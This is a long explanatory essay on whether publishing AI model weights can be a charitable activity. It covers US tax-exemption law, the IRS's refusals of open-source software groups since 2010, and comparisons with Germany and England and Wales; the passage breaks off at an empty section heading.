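# Is releasing AI model weights a charitable public benefit or a hazard?

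## What does releasing model weights mean, and what makes a body charitable in tax law?

Model weights are the numbers, set during an AI model's training, that determine how it responds to a user's input. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model through a website or an app, or it can post the weights online for anyone to download. Most developers are companies and choose largely on commercial grounds. A few are charities, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as one. A charity has to justify the choice by its mission and, in the United States, must also meet the conditions of its income tax exemption.

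### What a person can do with the weights

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) divide an advanced AI model into its training data, its code and its weights. The weights are the expensive part because producing them takes a long training run on a great deal of computing hardware. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights has the product of that run without paying for it.

Someone who uses a model through a hosted service never receives the weights. Their requests go to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back answers. This lets the developer filter requests and answers and cut off customers who break its rules. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describe this control over access as one of the main tools a developer has for keeping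 a model safe.

A person who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines without anyone else seeing what goes in or comes out. This privacy might appeal to a hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building, but also to a fraudster.

The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing than the original training. A university might fine-tune a general model on court judgments in a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful acts. Özcan and colleagues note that people can alter an open model's outputs this way at little cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken its safety training by accident.

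Finally, the holder can inspect the model's internals by recording its calculations as it runs, changing some of the numbers, and seeing what happens. Some questions about a model cannot be answered without this access. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an auditor who can only type questions and read answers cannot assess what the model would do after somebody modified it.

### Why nobody can take a release back

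Weights are computer files. Once they are public, people copy them, share them and store them beyond the developer's control. The developer can slow the spread by removing its own download page, and it can publish a safer model in the hope that users will switch, but neither step deletes existing copies. If a closed model turns out to have a problem, its host can correct it or switch it off for everyone at once.

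Developers often attach licence conditions to the files they publish, but they can enforce those conditions only against people they can find and sue. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though the licence prohibited military use.

### From closed to fully open

Developers have more than two options. The UK institute's researchers describe a continuum of access, where a developer can widen access in stages and watch what happens at each stage before a final release. They also describe using "know your customer" checks, as banks do, to grant access selectively. Four positions on the continuum matter most for a charity deciding what to do with a model.

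| Position | What outsiders get | What they can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Use through the developer's service or a licensed host's | Send requests and read answers, plus whatever extras the host offers | Yes |
| Gated access | Access to the model, or to its internals, for approved users under conditions | Whatever the conditions allow, which may include fine-tuning or inspection | Yes, as long as the weights stay with the developer |
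| Open-weight model | The weights, for anyone to download | Run, fine-tune and inspect the model privately | No |
| Fully open model | The weights, training data, code and documentation | All of that, and also check or repeat the training | No |

The third row covers a very wide range. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, and found some about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but an argument that holds for a small model that runs on a laptop may not hold for one close to the best in the world.

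Journalists and developers often call any downloadable model "open source". In software, source code is the text that programmers write and read, and an open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a program, usually for any purpose. Open-weight models often fall short of this standard because the developer withholds the training data or part of the code, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch, or because the licence forbids certain uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition for software, has published one for AI that keeps the fuller standard, and many "open" models do not meet it.

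Another difference is that a programmer can read source code and work out what each line does, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Weights do in practice let people change how a model behaves, which is much of what source code is for, so the comparison partly holds. This matters in law because the most relevant tax decisions, including a run of refusals after 2010, concern organisations that gave away source code.

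### Nonprofit and tax-exempt are different things

A nonprofit is not necessarily tax-exempt, though many people use the terms interchangeably. Williamson, a lawyer who has advised free and open-source software groups, distinguishes the two in *FOSS Nonprofits*. A nonprofit is a body that is not owned by shareholders or members and does not exist for their profit. An exempt body is one that qualifies for special tax treatment because its mission and work meet certain criteria. Nonprofit status comes from a state and exemption from federal law. Forming a nonprofit under state law does not by itself free a body from federal income tax, according to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Frequently asked questions about applying for tax exemption*. Most bodies that want exemption as charities have to apply for it.

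The most relevant exemption here is in section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. A body that qualifies pays no federal income tax on its exempt work, and its donors can generally deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it may not take part in election campaigns, make lobbying a substantial part of what it does, or pass its earnings to the people who control it. If it closes, its assets must go to another exempt purpose or to government.

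An applicant for exemption under section 501(c)(3) has to pass two tests set out in the IRS regulation *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019). The organisational test requires the applicant's founding documents to limit it to exempt purposes. Most disputes over software and AI arise under the operational test, which concerns what the applicant does.

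The statute requires a body to operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes. Under the regulation, the body must engage primarily in activities that accomplish those purposes, and no more than an insubstantial part of its activities may serve any other purpose. The regulation sets no percentage. Courts have applied the limit on other activities strictly. In a 1945 case about the Better Business Bureau of Washington, D.C., the Supreme Court held that a single substantial non-exempt purpose defeats exemption, however many exempt purposes the body also has. The bureau educated the public about fraud, but it also aimed to help the business community prosper.

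A charity can run a business as a substantial part of its work if the business furthers its exempt purpose, so charging for access to a model does not by itself determine whether a body is charitable.

### The exempt purposes that could fit an AI developer

A body needs only one exempt purpose, and it does not lose its exemption for claiming the wrong one if it in fact serves another. Four exempt purposes are relevant to a charity that builds AI.

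**Charitable** has a wider meaning in law than in ordinary speech. It covers relief of the poor and distressed, but also the advancement of education or science, the upkeep of public buildings and works, and lessening the burdens of government.

**Educational** purposes cover training individuals to improve their abilities and instructing the public on subjects useful to the individual and beneficial to the community. Schools, museums, zoos and public lectures qualify.

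**Scientific** research qualifies when a body carries it out in the public interest. The body can show this by making the results, including any patents, copyrights, processes or formulae, available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis. It can also show it by doing the research for a government, or by directing the research towards benefiting the public, for instance by seeking a cure for a disease or publishing the findings. Work that ordinarily accompanies commercial operations, such as designing equipment or routinely inspecting products, does not count as scientific research.

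A body, including an AI developer, does not qualify under the scientific category if it keeps more than an insubstantial part of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research and does not make them available to the public. It may grant one party an exclusive licence only where no other practicable arrangement would let the public benefit. These rules date from tax years beginning after 1960, and their drafters plainly did not have model weights in mind.

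The regulation's example of **testing for public safety** is testing consumer products, such as electrical goods, to find out whether the public can use them safely. The IRS has accepted a body that ran safety tests on pleasure boats, but refused one that inspected and certified cargo containers and another that tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies. Unlike gifts to bodies in the other categories, gifts to a body that qualifies only as a safety tester are not deductible.

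### Who has to benefit

A food bank that gives groceries to anyone in the county who cannot afford them serves what lawyers call a charitable class. Nobody could list the recipients in advance, because people fall on hard times and recover, and the law has long treated their kind of need as charitable. If the same volunteers collected money for five families they had already chosen, those families would not form a charitable class. The IRS's *Disaster relief* requires the group to be so large that nobody can identify the potential beneficiaries individually, or so indefinite that the community as a whole benefits. Even the staff of one employer can form a charitable class for disaster relief, provided that the fund is also open to victims of future disasters.

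A class of beneficiaries does not qualify as charitable just because it is large. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), a staff manual that the agency says nobody may cite as law, describes several cases in which large groups failed. A fund to protect the pensions of 25,000 retired teachers did not benefit a big enough section of the public. An association that ran services and facilities for a private housing development of more than 100,000 residents also failed, because the court saw the residents as owners and tenants in a property scheme and found too little public element. Need also matters, so paying pensions to a company's former workers is not charitable if they already live in comfort.

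The corresponding danger is private benefit. Suppose that a trade school teaches welding to anyone in town who applies, and its graduates work wherever they like. Local firms gain skilled staff only as a by-product. Now suppose that one shipyard picks the students, has the school teach on the shipyard's equipment and hires every graduate. The school has then become the shipyard's training department, even if the teaching is just as good.

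The U.S. Tax Court's *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989) concerned a real school much like that one. The academy trained people for jobs such as campaign manager and finance director. It had a regular faculty and curriculum and took no part in any campaign. But it had grown out of a training programme run by the National Republican Congressional Committee, the campaign body of Republicans in the House of Representatives, and the committee's general counsel had incorporated it. The court refused the academy tax exemption because the benefit to Republican candidates and party bodies was more than incidental.

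A private benefit is "incidental" only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a necessary by-product of the public good. The IRS accepted a group that cleaned up a lake for public recreation, although lakeside owners gained, because cleaning the lake unavoidably helped them. Second, the benefit must be small compared with the public good. An art gallery that passed 90 per cent of its sale prices to the artists failed the second condition.

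In the academy case, the IRS argued that a secondary benefit is incidental when it is spread broadly, but not when the activity is aimed at a particular private interest. This is probably the most important distinction in the doctrine for anyone who gives away software or weights. Companies will inevitably use a free and useful tool, so it matters whether they benefit as part of the public or are the users the developer made it for.

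Private benefit can go to anyone inside or outside the organisation. When the people who control a charity take its earnings for themselves, lawyers call it inurement, and the law forbids even small amounts.

### Exemption without deductible gifts

A body that cannot meet these conditions may still avoid income tax under another part of section 501(c). A trade association can qualify under section 501(c)(6) if it works to improve conditions for a whole line of business. Serving individual firms or promoting one brand is not enough, and the association may not run a business of a kind ordinarily run for profit. The Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux operating system and much other open-source software, is a 501(c)(6) organisation. A social welfare organisation qualifies under section 501(c)(4) if it works primarily for the common good and general welfare of a community. Williamson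 knew of only one in open source, the Open Source Geospatial Foundation.

Both kinds may lobby more freely than a charity, but donors generally cannot deduct gifts to them as charitable contributions. IRS rules do let a business deduct payments to a trade association that are an ordinary and necessary expense. The lack of a charitable deduction therefore matters little to a body funded by corporate membership fees, but it is a serious disadvantage for one that hopes for large gifts from individuals.

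### Charitable in law, and good on balance

Whether a release is charitable in law depends on the purposes of the body that makes it and on who benefits. The law weighs the public's gain against the gain of particular people or firms. None of the tests above requires an examiner to assess the harm that strangers might later do with what a charity gives away.

Whether a release does more good than harm depends on what people do with the weights, what researchers and others gain from them, and how much harm the release adds beyond what people could already cause with other models and tools. This added harm is called marginal risk. A developer has to judge all this before the release because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

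An organization's charitable status doesn't determine whether releasing a model helps or harms the public. A charity could satisfy every legal test and still publish a model that makes a dangerous weapon easier to build. A company with no claim to tax exemption could do a great deal of good by publishing one, even if its only aim was to undercut a rival. A charity that withheld a dangerous model might be acting well, but the IRS might then question how the public benefits from research that nobody else can use.

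## How have tax authorities treated open-source organisations since the 1990s?

Until about 2010, the IRS regularly granted charitable exemption to groups whose main work was writing software and giving it away. Since then it has refused many similar groups, without first announcing a change of policy. This record is the closest available guide to how an examiner might react to a charity that wants to publish model weights.

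### Approvals before 2010

Open-source software was new in the 1990s, and the IRS approved tax exemption for several organisations set up to develop, license and maintain it, according to Gniady in *IRS Continues to Close Open-Source Software Out of Tax-Exempt Universe*. In 2003 it approved the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company that makes the Firefox web browser, as a developer of free internet applications. Williamson lists the Free Software Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation as approved too. All three made general-purpose software that banks could use as freely as schools could.

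An application took around nine months. The IRS approved them so regularly that some groups drafted their own papers without a lawyer, assuming it was enough to give the software away and make no profit from it. Williamson thinks the IRS's long history of approvals partly justified these groups.

These older charities have kept their exemption, so two groups doing much the same work can have different tax status because one applied in 2003 and the other in 2013. In *FOSS & the IRS*, Moglen (2014) told the older charities they had no need to worry as long as they stayed within their mission. His organisation, the Software Freedom Law Center, does legal work for free-software projects and had helped many of them apply.

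### The 2010 watch list

In 2004, IRS staff who screen applications began keeping lists of things to watch for. They first used the lists to treat identical applications consistently, and later to look for fraud, abuse and links to terrorism. In August 2010 they combined these lists into a new document, the "be on the lookout" list, according to TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. Williamson dates the list a few months earlier.

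Techdirt's *IRS Targeted Open Source Groups Seeking Non-Profit Status* (2013) reproduces one entry, headed "Open Source Software". In it, the IRS described groups that wanted exemption as a charity or a trade association to develop software together. It wrote that their members were "usually the for-profit business or for-profit support technicians of the software". It said it had no specific guidance and told examiners to pass any such case to a manager.

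Salon's *Why is the IRS “targeting” free software?* (2013) suggested replacing "usually" with "often" in this description, and said that "flagging for review" described the practice better than "targeting". Williamson calls the entry a gross caricature, but he also reports that some software companies tried to run their development as a charity while selling services through a related business. In *Not Just The Tea Party* (2014), Erb, a tax lawyer, likewise accepted that the IRS had reason to suspect some applicants of being fronts for corporate projects, but objected to flagging every applicant because of them.

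It never became clear why the IRS singled out open source. Williamson asked one of the agents involved, who claimed not to know but guessed that an audit of an existing organisation had raised doubts about the rest, or that applications had increased.

Three or four agents in the technical unit of the IRS's exempt organisations division reviewed every open-source application and advised the examiners below them. The IRS sent many applicants several rounds of questions about commercial uses of their software and asked whether they would change their licences to prohibit for-profit use. A group that agreed would no longer have been an open-source project in the accepted sense, since open-source licences allow use for any purpose.

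The average wait rose from about nine months to perhaps two or three years, and some groups waited even longer. Waits also grew for other kinds of applicants in these years, so the list was not the only cause.

The IRS abolished the list in June 2013, after a national scandal over its use against conservative political groups. The inspector general later found that the IRS might have used 259 criteria to pick out applications between 2004 and 2013, and studied 17 of them. The published audit lists 14 of the 17, with the other three redacted. Open source is not among the 14, so the audit gives no count of the open-source groups that the IRS held up. Williamson estimates that there were "dozens".

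### The Yorba Foundation

In the best-known refusal from this period, the IRS turned down the Yorba Foundation, which wrote desktop programs for the Linux operating system, including a photo organiser and an email reader. Yorba applied for charitable exemption in December 2009. The IRS sent it two sets of questions in 2010 and rejected the application on 22 May 2014.

The IRS removes applicants' names from the denial letters it publishes. Each letter binds only the applicant, and nobody may cite it as precedent. The letter in Ezel's *Open-source media tools fail the operational test*, transcribed by a tax research service, has the same date and wording, including the description of the applicant, as a copy of the IRS letter that circulates under Yorba's name.

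Yorba told the IRS that 90 per cent of its activity was developing open-source software and the rest was fundraising, promotion and running its website. Yorba argued that its tools helped the poor because they replaced programs that could cost $1,000 a licence, but it did not know who had downloaded them. The IRS decided that Yorba's purpose was to produce a product, and objected mainly that anyone could use the product for anything.

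Such a letter is only a proposal at first. The applicant has 30 days to protest and can also ask the IRS's Appeals Office to review the case. Yorba did neither, saying publicly that it could not afford "an arduous legal battle". The refusal became final on 6 November 2014, almost five years after the application.

The IRS had stopped using the watch list eleven months before it proposed refusing Yorba's application. The manager who signed the proposed refusal still worked in the technical unit, where the special reviewers had worked. The list probably explains Yorba's long wait better than it explains the result, since the IRS kept refusing similar applicants for years.

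### Who passed and who failed from 2010 to 2014

The Open Source Initiative and the Software Freedom Conservancy, two bodies that support open-source projects, formed a working group to find out what was happening. Williamson, who reported its findings, had advised some of the refused applicants as a lawyer, so he was not a neutral observer.

The groups that won charitable exemption mostly wrote software for a purpose that the IRS already recognised as charitable or educational. The Apereo Foundation served schools and universities, OpenMRS made a medical records system for clinics and hospitals, particularly in developing countries, and the Sahana Software Foundation made software for disaster relief. Most of the groups that failed to win exemption wrote general-purpose software. BigBlueButton made a web conferencing program, and OpenFOAM made tools for engineers who model fluid flow. The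 OpenID and OpenSocial foundations worked on web standards.

Apereo supported a calendar system that would suit a business as well as a university. Williamson saw little difference between it and BigBlueButton's program except the audience Apereo had chosen.

Audience doesn't explain every decision. The LEAP Encryption Access Project, which worked on secure private communication, applied for exemption as a social welfare organisation and failed. The Calyx Institute, Brave New Software and the Internet Security Research Group had much the same aim and won charitable exemption, which is normally harder to get. The IRS refused OpenFOAM as a charity but accepted the Open Source Geospatial Foundation as a social welfare organisation, although both wrote software mainly for engineering and education. Williamson suspects that some close cases depended on the quality of the application and the temperament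 of the examiner.

Some organisations also won approval by persisting after a refusal. The IRS rejected an application from Brave New Software, which was developing tools to get round internet censorship, then approved it after a protest. The OSET Institute, which makes software for auditable digital voting, also got a refusal reversed, but it waited seven years and spent more than $100,000 on legal fees, and its founders drew on their retirement accounts to sustain it. Most small software projects could not have sustained that wait and expense.

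### Refusals after the watch list ended

After the scandal, the IRS chief counsel's office took over the second review of difficult applications from the technical unit. The IRS also introduced a short application form, the 1023-EZ, for smaller groups, and moved some of its scrutiny from new applications to annual returns.

Free-software lawyers noticed an improvement. In *Posts tagged “IRS”*, Moglen's organisation, SFLC, told new projects that they could expect "fast, favorable review". Williamson heard of fewer refusals, though he thought fewer groups were probably applying. The legal commentary *More 501(c)(3) Rejections*, which discusses a 2021 refusal of a cryptocurrency software developer, said that the IRS had settled close to the right approach, approving groups with a strong connection to charity, education or science and refusing those that mainly helped businesses.

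The published letters suggest that tax authorities took a harder line. Besides Yorba's, two came out in 2015. Ezel's *Determination Letter 201505041* concerns a free media player, and Ezel's *Determination Letter 201533014* concerns tools for transcribing and remixing online audio and video.

In many of the later cases, a company or an insider stood to gain. EY's *Organization promoting open source software for physicians fails to qualify* (2018) describes two of them. One group promoted free software for running doctors' offices, and its website directed users to firms that sold support, some with ties to its board. The other planned open-source bionic devices for people with amputations and was making the first one for an officer's relative.

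The applicant in Ezel's transcription of a December 2021 letter planned to maintain software for a network that connects sensors to the internet. A company had invented the technology, sold devices for the network and was going to donate software to the group. Ezel's *Open-source software worker cooperative denied 501(c)(3) exemption* concerns a group that planned to share its earnings among the members who did the work. In Ezel's *Open-source software group denied charitable exemption*, volunteers developed an operating system, but a company owned the copyrights. The IRS could have refused most of these applicants on private-benefit grounds even if they had made something other than software.

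More recently the IRS has refused exemption mainly because the software is open. The group it refused in July 2025 planned to develop good practice for open-source projects, run workshops and training, and set up a certification registry. It also planned to write software primarily for nonprofits, schools and public bodies, but anyone who accepted the licence could use it. Gniady reports that the IRS treated open-source development as a non-exempt purpose in itself. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Denies Open-Source Software Company's Tax-Exempt Request* (2025) adds that a for-profit company maintained and funded the applicant, so private benefit may also have been a concern.

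An IRS refusal letter from December 2025 involved no such company. The applicant was building a free program that would let people in censored countries set up and share proxies, which are relay computers that get round website blocks. It also researched how censorship works, and it charged nothing for support. Ezel's *Determination Letter 202429017* describes the IRS's 2024 refusal of another maker of anti-censorship software. Ezel's *501(c)(3) denied, an open-source blockchain software project fails* covers a second refusal from December 2025. Ezel's *IRS denies § 501(c)(3) exemption to an open-source software organization* covers the latest refusal, from February 2026. That applicant had a single board member and wrote patches that add or remove features in mobile apps.

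| Published | What the applicant made or planned | Main ground of refusal | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Open-source bionic devices | Private benefit, including to an officer's relative | EY |
| 2018 | Software for doctors' offices | Private benefit to doctors and to support firms | EY |
| December 2021 | Software for a wireless sensor network | Commercial advantage to the company behind the technology and to device makers | Ezel |
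| May 2022 | Software tools from a worker cooperative | Private benefit to members, commercial fees and unrestricted use | Ezel |
| February 2024 | A volunteer-built operating system | Unrestricted use, and private benefit to the copyright owner and board members | Ezel |
| July 2024 | Software to get round internet censorship | Several grounds, starting with its founding articles | Ezel |
| July 2025 | Good practice and software for nonprofits, schools and public bodies | Open-source development as a non-exempt purpose | Gniady |
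| December 2025 | A program for setting up anti-censorship proxies | Unrestricted use and no charitable class | IRS |
| December 2025 | Blockchain software | Service to private interests | Ezel |
| February 2026 | Tools and patches for mobile apps | Unrestricted use, and founding articles that were too broad | Ezel |

The IRS publishes its reasons when it refuses a group but not when it approves one, so these letters cannot show what share of open-source applicants fail. Many groups with a clear educational or medical purpose may win approval without anyone noticing.

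Even so, having a charitable audience seems to help an applicant less than it did between 2010 and 2014. The July 2025 applicant aimed at schools and nonprofits, much as Apereo had. The two makers of anti-censorship software did the same kind of work as Brave New Software. The software for doctors' offices was somewhat like OpenMRS, but the board's ties to support firms weaken that comparison.

The short form has not spared applicants from scrutiny. The operating system group and the mobile app group both used it, and the IRS asked them detailed questions and then rejected their applications. Williamson had advised open-source groups to avoid the form because it might lead to nasty surprises later.

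The IRS also reuses wording across cases. In its 2021 letter on the wireless network, it wrote that the software would give a commercial advantage to "these providers and producers", meaning the firms that supplied the network. The same phrase appears in the December 2025 letter, with no earlier reference to any providers or producers. An applicant with unusual circumstances may therefore struggle to get an answer that addresses those circumstances.

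### Trade associations

Exemption as a trade association has not been a reliable alternative for open-source groups. In 2014 the IRS told the OpenStack Foundation, founded by the company Rackspace, that it planned to refuse the foundation's application. The IRS reversed its position after the foundation protested.

Another applicant that year did worse. According to an IRS (2014) letter, the group developed open-source communications software and had universities as its members. It first applied as a charity, then under a different category. Its contracts passed all its membership fees to a company its founders had created, which employed three of its five directors. The IRS found that the group was promoting a particular product and serving its own members rather than a whole line of business.

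In 2025 the IRS refused trade-association status to a group that promoted and maintained open-source blockchain software, for nearly the opposite reason. Gniady explains that the software could help a broad range of businesses, so it was not tied to a specific line of business. The university group had been refused eleven years earlier, though Gniady thought the 2025 refusal might be among the first of its kind.

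### Protests, appeals and the courts

An applicant that disagrees with the IRS can ask a court for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on whether it qualifies, but it must first use every remedy inside the IRS. An applicant that does not protest within the 30 days loses the right to sue. Yorba and the applicants in the letters of 2021, May 2022, February 2024 and February 2026 gave up this right.

At least one group's case reached the Appeals Office, which issued a refusal in April 2017. The office found that the group's software development, member services and referrals served private interests to a substantial degree (Ezel, *Determination Letter 201717048*).

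In 2025, Gniady expected the refusals to continue until the IRS issued guidance or a refused group took its claim to the Tax Court, which implies that neither had happened. *Open-Source Coders Who Benefit the Public Should Be Tax-Exempt* (2025), a Bloomberg Tax opinion article, called on the IRS to issue guidance or a revenue ruling, a published statement of how it applies the law. The letter published in February 2026 contains no sign of either. In it, the IRS cited general regulations, the 1945 Better Business Bureau case and a 1971 ruling about a medical society.

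The IRS's position on open source has therefore had little outside testing. A court might uphold it, but the known protests give some reason to doubt that it would, because OpenStack, Brave New Software and OSET all persuaded the IRS to reverse itself. These groups may have had unusually strong cases, or more money and patience than the groups that gave up.

### Germany, and England and Wales

German tax offices treat a body as charitable if it selflessly benefits the general public through purposes listed in the country's Fiscal Code. In 2024 the list included science and education but not software, so a software group had to fit its work under one of the listed purposes. That year Mastodon, which develops open-source software for social networks, lost the charitable status of its German company. Mastodon said the tax office had given no explanation. German tax offices keep such files confidential,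 so outsiders cannot tell whether the office objected to the software or to something else about the company.

In England and Wales, the Charities Act 2011 requires all of a charity's purposes to be on a statutory list and to benefit the public. The list includes the advancement of education and of science, but not software. The benefit can go to the public in general or to a sufficient section of it, so an open-source group should not fail the public benefit test merely because anyone may download its work. It would still have to show that the software advances a listed purpose.

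## Do the tax authority's reasons for refusing open-source developers hold up?

The IRS (2025) refused tax exemption to the maker of free anti-censorship software, in a letter released that December. Almost all its objections were to the software itself. It found that writing open-source software was a substantial part of the group's work and served no exempt purpose, so the group failed the operational test.

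Much of the reasoning goes back to 2014, when the IRS refused the Yorba Foundation. In that refusal, published as *Determination Letter 201505040* (2015), the agency argued at length several points that it covered in a sentence or two in December 2025.

### Unrestricted use

The IRS noted that the licence lets anyone in the world use the program for any purpose, including nonexempt ones such as commerce, recreation, personal use, election campaigning and lobbying. It concluded that the developer itself had a substantial nonexempt purpose, and that one such purpose is enough to defeat exemption.

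This attributes the users' purposes to the developer. The IRS relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), but in that case the bureau itself had the commercial aim. A shopkeeper's use of a program does not give its developer a commercial aim. By the IRS's reasoning, a public library would have a campaigning purpose because a candidate's staff might borrow books on how to win elections.

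Jim Nelson of Yorba asked whether a San Francisco charity that plants trees around the city would stop being a charity if one of its trees shaded a café's customers. He also pointed to the Apache web server, which many for-profit businesses use although its developer is a charity. Andrew Leahey, a tax attorney writing in Bloomberg Tax, compared open-source developers with nonprofits that produce free textbooks for underfunded schools. A commercial tutor can download the same textbooks, but the IRS does not withdraw the publisher's exemption because of it.

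These comparisons show that a charity can let businesses use what it provides, but not that writing software is charitable. Free textbooks have an educational purpose and planting trees improves a city, regardless of who uses them. The IRS could reasonably ask Yorba to name a purpose of this kind for a photo organiser. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the IRS asked in June 2010 how Yorba differed from a commercial software company, apart from giving its software away. The EFF accepted that some open-source projects fit section 501(c)(3) poorly, but thought it too inflexible to refuse a group because of what third parties might do with its software.

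Giving something away is not enough to make it charitable. The IRS cited a 1972 ruling on an organization that provided management advice to charities without making a profit. The organization did not qualify as charitable because ordinary business services do not become charitable just because the provider forgoes a profit.

The Apache comparison is also weak because the IRS might have been wrong to approve Apache. It does show that the IRS has treated similar groups differently, which is unfair to Yorba. Yorba argued in its application that earlier approvals of comparable groups supported its case. The IRS replied by discussing a copyright case Yorba had cited, but never explained why it had approved the earlier groups.

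Unrestricted use therefore does not prove that a developer has a nonexempt purpose. But the law still requires the developer, as the applicant, to show that its software serves an exempt purpose.

### Routine development and scientific research

The IRS decided that the anti-censorship group was not doing scientific research, because its work was routine design, development, testing and distribution, much like a commercial software company's. The agency added that publishing the source code did not change this.

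The IRS is right about how the rule works. Open results help show that research is in the public interest, but the activity must already be scientific research, and publishing its results doesn't make it research.

The IRS supported its conclusion with two rulings from the 1960s. *Rev. Rul. 65-1* (1965) concerned a foundation that paid for the development of labour-saving farm machinery. When a machine worked in the field, the foundation sought a patent in its own name and licensed a manufacturer to build and sell it, sometimes exclusively. It spent the royalties on developing more machines. The IRS refused exemption. It reasoned that the foundation's design work was incidental to a commercial operation, and that restrictive licences would mainly help the chosen manufacturers, even though cheaper crops might eventually help the public.

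Only the first reason carries over to open-source software. An open licence gives everyone, including every manufacturer, the same rights, so it removes the favouritism that troubled the IRS in 1965. The IRS noted in its December letter that the foundation had kept its rights, but did not discuss this difference.

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968) gives the agency better support. It concerned an organisation that tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, which needed the results to get the drugs approved for sale. Scientific and medical journals were free to publish the results, but the IRS still classed the testing as ordinary commercial work. The ruling shows that openness alone does not make a commercial service scientific. However, the companies chose which drugs to test and provided all the organisation's income. The anti-censorship group planned to give away its software and support,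 although it might seek outside funding for custom work. The IRS did not identify any company that had ordered the group's work.

The exclusion for commercial work is hard to apply to software because companies carry out almost every kind of computing research. If research were excluded whenever a company might do something similar, hardly any would qualify. The regulation's examples of excluded work are narrower, such as ordinary product testing and the design of equipment or buildings. The regulation also allows a good deal of commercial benefit. Applied research can qualify as well as basic research, and so can research meant to attract industry to an area, even if a sponsor gets the patents.

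*Midwest Research Institute v. United States*, decided in 1983 by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, points the same way. The government did not challenge the tax exemption of the institute, a nonprofit laboratory founded partly to assist industry by applying science. It argued only that some of the institute's income was taxable as unrelated business income, and the court ruled mostly for the institute. Beyond such cases, the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* finds little guidance on what "scientific" means.

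The IRS had a strong argument against Yorba on this point. Yorba made finished desktop programs and described no research methods, and the IRS observed that its testing was for fixing programming errors, not checking scientific hypotheses. But the anti-censorship group listed empirical research on emerging censorship first among its activities, and planned to study new blocking techniques and share its findings with universities. The IRS recorded these plans and then assessed the group as though it only wrote software. The studies might well have qualified by themselves, but the application might still have failed, because a substantial amount of nonexempt software work is enough to disqualify a group.

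### The public as a charitable class

The IRS next argued that the software did not serve a charitable class. It accepted that the users were an open-ended group, but said the applicant had not limited its software to people with a charitable need. In Yorba's case, it had added that the general public is by definition not poor, and had defined poverty as an income below 60 per cent of the area median.

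For this rule, the IRS relied on the American Campaign Academy case, where the U.S. Tax Court asked whether Republican candidates and party bodies had charitable characteristics. The court had to ask because the academy's training mainly helped one party, however large. The IRS also cited the private housing development case. In both cases, a large group shared a private interest. It is a considerable step from there to say that a benefit open to everybody fails because not everybody is needy.

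Many charities serve people without asking about their needs. The regulation lists museums, zoos and symphony orchestras as educational organisations, and people can visit them whatever their income. In the lake clean-up ruling cited in its December letter, the IRS approved a benefit to the general public without requiring boaters to be poor. A charity must show that its beneficiaries are in need when its purpose is to relieve need, but generally not when it advances education or science or maintains a public facility.

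The IRS seems partly to accept this. It wrote that open-source software is not "an innately charitable activity" and that the applicant had not limited use to a charitable class. That leaves developers two ways to qualify, which are to limit use to such a class or to show that the software is inherently charitable. The legal commentary *More 501(c)(3) Rejections* offers a similar reading, in which a developer whose software is open to everyone has to explain what is inherently charitable about it. This rule is much more defensible than a ban on serving the public, and it would explain why software for hospitals or disaster relief has sometimes qualified.

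If that is the rule, the IRS applied it poorly in December. The applicant had said its main users would be people in heavily censored countries. The IRS never discussed whether these people have a charitable need, or whether helping them reach information is charitable in itself. Its summary of the regulation also left out the advancement of education or science and the defence of "human and civil rights secured by law", two purposes it had included in Yorba's letter. These were probably the applicant's most promising arguments.

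The IRS might have rejected them anyway. A right "secured by law" may not include access to websites that a user's own government bans, and the applicant may never have argued the point. But an applicant can qualify without naming the correct purpose, so the IRS should at least have considered them.

### A limited class and an open licence

An open-source developer cannot solve this problem by changing its licence. Free-software developers recognise four freedoms, and Nelson pointed out that the IRS's objections conflict with three of them, which are the freedoms to run a program for any purpose, pass on copies, and pass on modified versions. A licence that allowed only poor people or schools to use a program would violate the first and probably the other two. Even if a developer accepted those restrictions, it would have to find out who was downloading its program and why, a prospect Nelson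 dreaded.

A developer that restricted its code to a needy group would probably also break the scientific category's rule that research bodies must share their copyrights on a nondiscriminatory basis. That rule requires a developer to open its work to everyone, but the IRS's view of charity requires it to exclude most people. A developer could in theory choose which requirement to meet, but the IRS has told open-source developers that their work meets neither.

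A more practical answer is to leave the licence open and choose an audience. One reader of Nelson's post suggested finding a group that needs a particular program and writing it for them, so that everyone else benefits only as a side effect. This fits the law of private benefit, which depends on what an activity is aimed at, and many of the successful applicants had done it.

The IRS has since made this approach less safe. In *Determination Letter 202530014*, released in July 2025, the IRS accepted that some of the applicant's work might be educational or charitable. The applicant had chosen schools, nonprofits and public bodies as its audience, but the IRS still held that the software served a nonexempt purpose because anyone could use it. Under that reasoning, a developer's choice of audience matters only if the licence restricts use to that audience, and software with such a licence is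 no longer open source.

The IRS is right to worry that any developer can say it hopes to help schools. An examiner who accepted such statements without evidence would have to approve almost everyone. But the IRS could ask for other evidence, such as who helped design the program, which institutions use it and where the developer spends its support budget. Developers can provide this evidence without restricting the licence.

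### Public works

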